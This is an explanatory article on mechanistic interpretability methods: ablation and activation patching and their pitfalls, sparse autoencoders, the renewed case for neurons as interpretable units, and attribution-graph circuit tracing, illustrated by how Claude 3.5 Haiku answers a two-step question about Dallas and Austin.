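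$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the important earlier component. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5, then $r$ contributes −1.0 in the intact model and +0.5 once the signal is gone. An experimenter who compared only these two points would see a backup that had switched on. Intermediate doses can distinguish a switch from a line.

The experiment used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably to the dose. Fifty-two of these were counterweights, which oppose the signal in the intact model, and the other 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two new doses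 with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Standing opposition is therefore the better explanation for much of the compensation, but it doesn't explain the other three heads. The line also held only for doses between −1 and +1.

Other components can compensate for an ablated one (self-repair), so a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Researchers can reduce this problem by disabling groups of components together, as in Wang and colleagues' completeness test, or by testing several intervention strengths instead of one.

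### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can also create a state that no prompt would produce. In the example of the head that writes 6 or 4, even the average, 5, is a value the head never writes. Patching uses real activations, but it combines parts of two runs that would not occur together.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) switched a film review from positive to negative by changing an adjective and a verb, and measured how far this moved Pythia-410m's verdict. They then copied only the activations at those two words from the negative review's run into the positive review's run. In two of the middle layers, this moved the verdict by up to 122% of the original amount, so the mixed state had a larger effect than the complete negative review.

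*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a pathway hidden if it is inactive on a network's natural activations but influences the output during an intervention. Departing from natural activations can be harmless, but it is "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, because the experiment then shows what the network can do rather than what it did. Closely matched prompts and small changes to the activations lower this risk. Researchers can also check whether the patched activation falls within the natural range for the class they want to imitate.

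### Dormant pathways in patched subspaces

Patching a single direction is especially prone to this problem. Makelov and colleagues show why with a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units are $h=(x,0,x)$, and its output is $0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

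Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the variation in the useless first unit to activate the dormant second one, so the patched direction only looks as if it stores the input.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues' circuit doesn't include. A learned direction in its neurons reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%, yet replacing the activations of all the neurons in that layer increased the lead by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, its effect fell to 13.5%. The same check on the direction in the residual stream only lowered its effect from 140.7% to 127.5%, so that direction is much more credible. (At 100% the two names are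 level.)

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next weights ignore, so a direction that represents something real can include such a part. They also point out that the MLP patch changed the answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer alone. That is a fair defence of treating the patch result as a lead, but it doesn't show that this MLP is part of the mechanism. Later layers receive the MLP's whole output, and replacing all of it had a small effect in the wrong direction.

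Tanyel and Ayvaz explain more generally how a part can have more effect than the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two activations and $w$ the gradient of the lead. Patching along a unit direction $d$ changes the lead by approximately

$$(d\cdot w)(d\cdot\Delta),$$

while patching everything changes it by $w\cdot\Delta$. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes back. With $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$, for example, the whole patch has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has −0.21.

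A method that rewards larger effects will tend to select such directions. At the last state before the output, copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt, so nothing the network does there can have a larger effect. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained distributed alignment search with the usual cross-entropy loss, the typical effect was 1.64 to 3 times that of changing the prompt, depending on the model. When they trained it to match the effect of changing the prompt, the result was typically within 3% of that effect.

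In six small models, patching the learned direction also had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested throughout the networks. At the verb of a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation had 9% of the effect of switching the review, while patching the learned direction had 86%. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers froze the attention patterns, so the learned-direction patch had worked largely by changing what later heads attended to.

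To check a patched direction, researchers can also patch the whole activation at the same place and report both effects, which takes little extra compute. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, it may be misleading, but a smaller effect doesn't prove that the direction is real. In the three-unit network, for example, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden state.

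### Scores that depend on the ablation

Even without learned directions, small choices in how a circuit is tested can change how good it looks. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit scored 87% when they replaced the outputs of the excluded heads with averages. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections between heads that Wang and colleagues had excluded from the circuit. The typical score then rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Ignoring the token positions in the circuit's definition lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

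The scores also varied widely between sentences. Some were in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points. Wang and colleagues had averaged the leads before calculating a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a much higher result. A circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can match the model well on average without explaining most of its individual predictions.

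Ablation methods can disagree about which connections belong to a circuit even when the correct algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from explicit instructions to calculate the share of characters so far that were "x". One attention head uses its connection to the input only to get each character's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Because positions are the same in every prompt, resample ablation leaves the information intact, and the connection seems unnecessary.

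Three automatic methods for finding circuits had earlier appeared to make mistakes on this network because researchers judged them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although the methods used resample ablation. All three were perfect when compared with the circuit for resample ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and that researchers should say which task they mean. They also recommend testing a circuit at the level where it is specified, such as by ablating connections if it consists of connections, and reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

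Other researchers have made the tests stricter. Bushnaq and colleagues search adversarially for the ablations that do the most damage, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a circuit reproduces both the model's correct answers and its mistakes.

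## Into which parts should the network be divided?

Before researchers can ablate or patch a component, they have to decide what counts as one. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole attention heads, and others have patched single neurons or learned directions. Researchers can't make this choice just by checking that the pieces add up to the original vector, because many different sets of pieces do. For example, (3, 1) equals both (3, 0) + (0, 1) and (2, 2) + (1, −1), and removing any of these four pieces could change the output.

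A division is useful if each part has the same role across prompts. Suppose one unit in an MLP layer adds 0.8 to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris". If the unit also favours Italian words in texts about Verdi and Fiat, a researcher can describe it once and reuse the description. If it is active for Italy, tax forms and chess openings, a description has to list all three with no explanation of why they belong together. Researchers therefore want units they can describe briefly, and they want only a few of them to matter on any one prompt.

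### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious candidates because their contributions add up to the whole output of an MLP layer (plus a constant in some models). But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they seem to respond to unrelated things. For example, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

Early results in language models looked even worse. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project in the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) and now believes that the field drew the wrong conclusion from such evidence.

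That conclusion was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Take two neurons, so that an activation is a point in a plane, and give five features the directions 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. To read a feature, take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only the feature at 0° is active, with strength 1, the five readings are

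$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31.$$

A later layer that discards all values up to 0.31 will identify the right feature. The first neuron is the horizontal coordinate, so it is positive for three of the five features and looks polysemantic.

The scheme fails when features occur together. If the features at 72° and 288° are both active, the activation is (0.62, 0). The reading is then 0.62 for the absent feature at 0° but only 0.19 for each of the two active features. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at the same time might treat the result as "apple".

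Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. More dimensions also help, because random directions then tend to overlap less. In the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the plane. Anthropic researchers trained a toy network to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When the features were rare enough, their directions formed regular shapes, including pentagons.

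*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons hold only two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are perpendicular and don't interfere. Rotating the axes by 45° would give each feature its own axis. If the two neurons held five features, no rotation could do this, and researchers would need a description with more directions than neurons.

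### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find those directions. It is a small second network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from the model. For an activation $x$, it computes a list of feature strengths $f$ and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

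ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each $d_i$ is a direction of length one that the autoencoder learns. There are usually many more directions than entries in $x$. The standard loss rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

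In the pentagon example, an autoencoder with five features could solve the problem exactly, as long as only one feature is active at a time. It would use 1.45 times each feature's direction as the encoder weights and −0.45 as every bias. The active feature then gets a strength of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours get 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45, which is zero. The autoencoder needs no labels in advance, and researchers label the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each is active.

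In early work, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which responded to recognisable things such as DNA sequences or Hebrew text. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* reports that its features responded to the same thing in different languages, and in images as well as text. When the researchers strongly amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge and mentioned it in almost every reply. Amplifying a feature for scam emails could make the model write one. Transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits, apply the same idea to the computation of an MLP layer.

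### What sparse autoencoders miss

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, and small errors can matter a lot. To measure them, researchers replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and see how much the prediction loss rises. They have often reported the result as "loss recovered", on a scale where 0% is the loss after zeroing the activations and 100% is the loss of the intact model. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 8.0, and inserting the autoencoder raises it to 2.12. The score is then

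$$\frac{8.0-2.12}{8.0-2.0}=98\%.$$

This sounds excellent, but for a strong language model the difference between 2.0 and 2.12 can represent a great deal of training. A better measure asks how much compute it would take to train a model to the worse loss. Loss tends to fall with training compute $C$ along a curve like $L(C)=E+kC^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. If $L_0$ is the intact model's loss and $L_1$ the loss with the autoencoder in place, the share of pretraining compute recovered is

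$$\left(\frac{L_0-E}{L_1-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With invented but plausible values of $E=1.7$ and $\alpha=0.15$, the autoencoder that recovered 98% of the loss recovers only about 11% of the compute.

In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents (its internal units) on GPT-4. With the autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about 10% of its compute. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. That loss came from one autoencoder at one layer, and a study of circuits needs several. In reply, Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but warned that the right scaling curve is hard to find, so any conversion to compute is uncertain.

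The missing part of the activation also affects the model's predictions. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's activations with their reconstructions damaged its predictions more than random changes of the same size did. Researchers who trace circuits through autoencoder features therefore often have to include an "error" unit, which holds whatever the features missed and has no interpretation.

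Features can be misleading, partly because of feature splitting. A small dictionary may have a single feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Both descriptions may be reasonable, but the number of "parts" in the model then depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

Feature absorption is worse because it makes labels wrong. Suppose the model represents the word "short" with two perpendicular directions, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself, each with strength 1. An autoencoder that uses both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature halfway between them can reconstruct the activation equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". A researcher who trusted its label would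 wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce convincing explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A plausible label is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives, as scientists in other fields do.

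In 2025 researchers also found that autoencoders were disappointing in practice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from that year in which methods trained on labelled examples often did better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets and found that the features gave no consistent advantage. In *AxBench*, simple prompting steered models better than autoencoder features did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, partly because linear probes had been better at detecting harmful requests. Work on autoencoders has continued, though, and Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* introduced a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

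### Are features directions at all?

The autoencoder's equation assumes that a concept's strength corresponds to the length of a vector and that concepts combine by addition. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tested both assumptions by steering ordinary language models. A single learned vector could steer a model towards four different tasks, depending on the coefficient that scaled it. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

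One objection is that gradient descent found strange vectors the model would never produce by itself. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that excludes these vectors, and sees no reason to consider autoencoder vectors more natural. The objection applies to any steering experiment, and it still seems important when the goal is to explain predictions. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts, but the experiments rule out treating linearity as a safe default.

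Bushnaq has a different objection, that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. An activation can have structure that nothing later in the network uses, but an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the whole activation will still learn features for that structure.

### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues, whose first results appeared in November 2025, questioned whether neurons had ever been compared fairly. They tested subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the most influential units in Llama 3.1 8B, and 40 new pairs to test them. They kept those units, replaced all the others with their average values, and measured how much of the correct verb's lead over the incorrect one remained.

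Earlier comparisons treated the entries of an MLP layer's output as its "neurons". Those entries are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations, which the layer then multiplies by its write vectors. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They also changed how they estimated each neuron's influence. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the output's sensitivity over several points between two activations, which is slow and noisy. Their method, RelP, fixes the attention shares, the divisor in the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values on the prompt. The model then behaves linearly, and a single backward pass gives the same kind of estimate as attribution patching. They used this linear version only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits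 in the original model.

About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons preserved almost the entire lead, and disabling them almost eliminated it. These circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as the state, and steering them changed the answer.

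This result shows that neurons can compete with the public autoencoders that Arora and colleagues tested, but a better dictionary might still give smaller circuits. Unlike autoencoders, neurons need no additional training and leave no error term.

Cammarata, at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October 2026 and argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation from the start. The argument begins with InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first described the problem. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

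Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known example discovered with Olah. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure needed to store and recover a feature this way.

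For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Modern gated neurons can have positive or negative activations, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that look polysemantic seem to have started with one meaning and gained related ones during training. One of them first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

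*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper published in November, reported more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

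They then traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Sharing a mode is different from sharing an obvious topic, because texts that seem unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way.

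Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined the outputs of neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream, so its output is simple even though its inputs make it look polysemantic. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

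In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. However, they interpreted the outputs with the J-lens, which can show only concepts that fit in a single token.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. It found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. At detecting harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders drew criticism for the same weakness in 2025.

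### Shares and numbers

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Seventeen of them were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token. The group allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit.

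In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other families showed the same pattern, though the increase was much smaller in some of them:

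| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The 7.8% figure also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

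Some of the apparent simplicity of expert neurons may come from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted tokens in two other mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

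These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits, because the two experiments tested different things. Arora and colleagues explained why one verb form scored higher than another, and they held all other neurons at their average activity, which preserves everything the test sentences have in common. The 23-model test zeroed the other neurons and required the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. Explaining why "have" beat "has" can take few neurons even if explaining the whole distribution would take hundreds of thousands.

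### Weak activations and thresholds

Much of the disagreement is about whether weak activations can be ignored. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely the researchers can describe it.

Weak contributions can still add up. Suppose each of the 3,776 neurons zeroed in a layer would change the lead of one token over another by 0.01 logits. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.6 logits, which is enough to reverse a close decision. If the signs are all the same, it is nearly 38. The small rise in average loss suggests that weak activations mostly don't reinforce each other like this, but an average over many tokens can't show that they were unimportant for a particular token.

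A 2.9% rise in loss may also be larger than it sounds. On the invented scaling curve above, raising a loss of 2.0 by 2.9% gives the loss of a model trained with about 31% of the original compute. The true figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could be quite different, but critics of autoencoders used this argument, and it applies equally to neurons. Bushnaq similarly argues that one could destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits and perhaps still get most common predictions roughly right.

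The threshold also affects how many functions a neuron seems to have. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Lowering the threshold changes it from a Titanic neuron to one that covers a loose family of topics. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations occur where the next word is "boat", a pattern the labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one function depends on such choices and warns against taking the 90% figure as precise. In a closer look at small samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

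The choice of texts matters as well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would still work on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. These cases are important because researchers want explanations partly to anticipate unfamiliar behaviour. A description that works only on ordinary text may add little to what a person could guess from reading the prompt.

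The answer may also differ between kinds of network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than the principal components of the activations (the directions along which the activations vary most). This is a reason not to assume that neurons are always the right units, though it doesn't refute Cammarata, who attributes the messy neurons in another early classifier to its architecture.

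### From labels to computations

Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions by giving them to another language model. Using only a neuron's description, the model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the model is right 95% of the time both for passages where the neuron fires and for those where it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the model would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but also wrongly pick out 495 where it doesn't.

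A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token and use the predictions in the network in place of the real activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage from disabling the neuron, relative to the most this method could repair. The other model could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions are at least partly accurate about when neurons fire.

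Explaining a prediction requires knowing when a neuron fires, what caused it to fire on this prompt, what it wrote, and which later components used that output. For example, a description of the John neuron's inputs can miss its output. Tigges and colleagues therefore study the surrounding circuit.

Facts are especially hard to explain one neuron at a time. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If so, a model can use combinations of neurons to store more facts than it has neurons, without arbitrary overlaps. A hundred neurons, for example, can form 161,700 different groups of three. The explanation of a fact would then combine understandable parts, but it would be longer than a single label.

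Superposition would remain in the network even if each MLP neuron represented a single feature. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, all writing to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so their write vectors must overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream for this reason, but not among the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression more, and that superposition in both places would create too much noise. Linsefors also notes that a recent method for splitting weights into subcomponents found fewer active subcomponents in MLP layers than there were neurons.

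Overlap in the stream makes the connections between units hard to interpret. The direct connection from one neuron to another is the dot product of the first neuron's write vector and the second's read vector. It can be large just because these vectors happen to overlap, even if the neurons never fire on the same text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Unlike Goodfire's researchers, they still regard neurons as polysemantic, but they argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect set of features. Anthropic had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the features they linked were never active together.

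## Can one prediction be traced from input to output?

Connections between features that never fire together make it hard to read a mechanism from the weights alone. They matter much less on a single prompt, because an inactive feature sends nothing to later features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used this in *Circuit Tracing* to trace individual predictions from the output token back to the words of the prompt. They developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it produced the graph of how Haiku adds 36 and 59.

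### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder avoids the nonlinearity in an MLP layer's neurons by replacing the whole layer. It learns to predict the layer's output from the same input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a read vector and a write vector, so the direct connection from one feature to a later one is the dot product of the first feature's write vector and the second's read vector, as it is for neurons.

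Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell}=\operatorname{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the transcoder's prediction of the MLP's output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Training reduces the squared error between $\hat y^\ell$ and $y^\ell$ and penalises feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

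Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, produce shorter graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features in layer 1. But the model's computation may follow the longer path. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The shorter graph hides this interaction.

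Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions produces a "replacement model" that keeps the original attention heads. Small errors in early layers then feed into later ones. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text. They don't give a single matching figure for Haiku's largest transcoder, but it reconstructs MLP outputs less accurately, with a normalised error of 21.7% against about 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

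A substitute that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain the original's predictions, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record the attention shares, the normalisation divisors, and the difference $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$ at every layer and position. They then fix the substitute's shares and divisors at the recorded values and add the differences back as error terms.

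The corrected version, called the local replacement model, produces exactly the same logits as the original. The error terms guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

### From edge weights to a readable graph

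An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The effect of a source $s$ on the input to a target $t$ is therefore a simple product,

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from the source's write vectors to the target's read vector, whether they run straight along the residual stream or through attention heads.

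Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4. A head moves the feature's write vector to the last position with an attention share of 0.5, and the moved vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the read vector of a "Texas" feature there. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the other edges into the Texas feature add up to 0.5, its total input is 1.7, and it fires if its threshold is below 1.7.

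Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one has to stop.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers make every edge positive and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now denotes the table of scaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

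For instance, if Texas features get 60% of their input from Dallas features and supply 50% of the input to an "Austin" feature, that path contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and keeps only one in 500 edges.

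Pruning the graph makes it less accurate. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, a mild setting left 236 nodes, while the default left 55 and lowered a score from 0.87 to 0.70. The score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from the remaining features.

People do the last step by hand, labelling the features and grouping those that play the same role on the prompt. In another acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that mattered was that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that worked well enough. The diagrams in their papers, with a dozen or so boxes, therefore depend on the researchers' judgement about what to show.

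### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues built, features for Dallas feed into features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" feed into features that promote the name of some capital. Both routes lead to features that raise the logit of "Austin" in particular. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does take two steps but also uses a shortcut alongside them. They also noticed a late feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" where that word is likely, and they suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

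This explanation describes the replacement model, so they tested it in Haiku itself by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and everything that depended on them but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely intact but weakened the features for naming a capital. Directly suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

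In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the middle step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Neither California nor Sacramento appears in the prompt, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer. Some other swaps, where the new features represented a place that isn't a US state, needed stronger steering, and strong steering is always a reason for some caution. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if the model could turn California into Sacramento at this point but didn't use Texas there. The state neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B support the same conclusion.

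The graph shows less about the second step. It has edges from Texas and from "capital" to "Austin", but it doesn't show how the network stores the fact that Austin, rather than Houston, is the capital. Lindsey and colleagues note that other researchers have studied single steps of recall in more depth.

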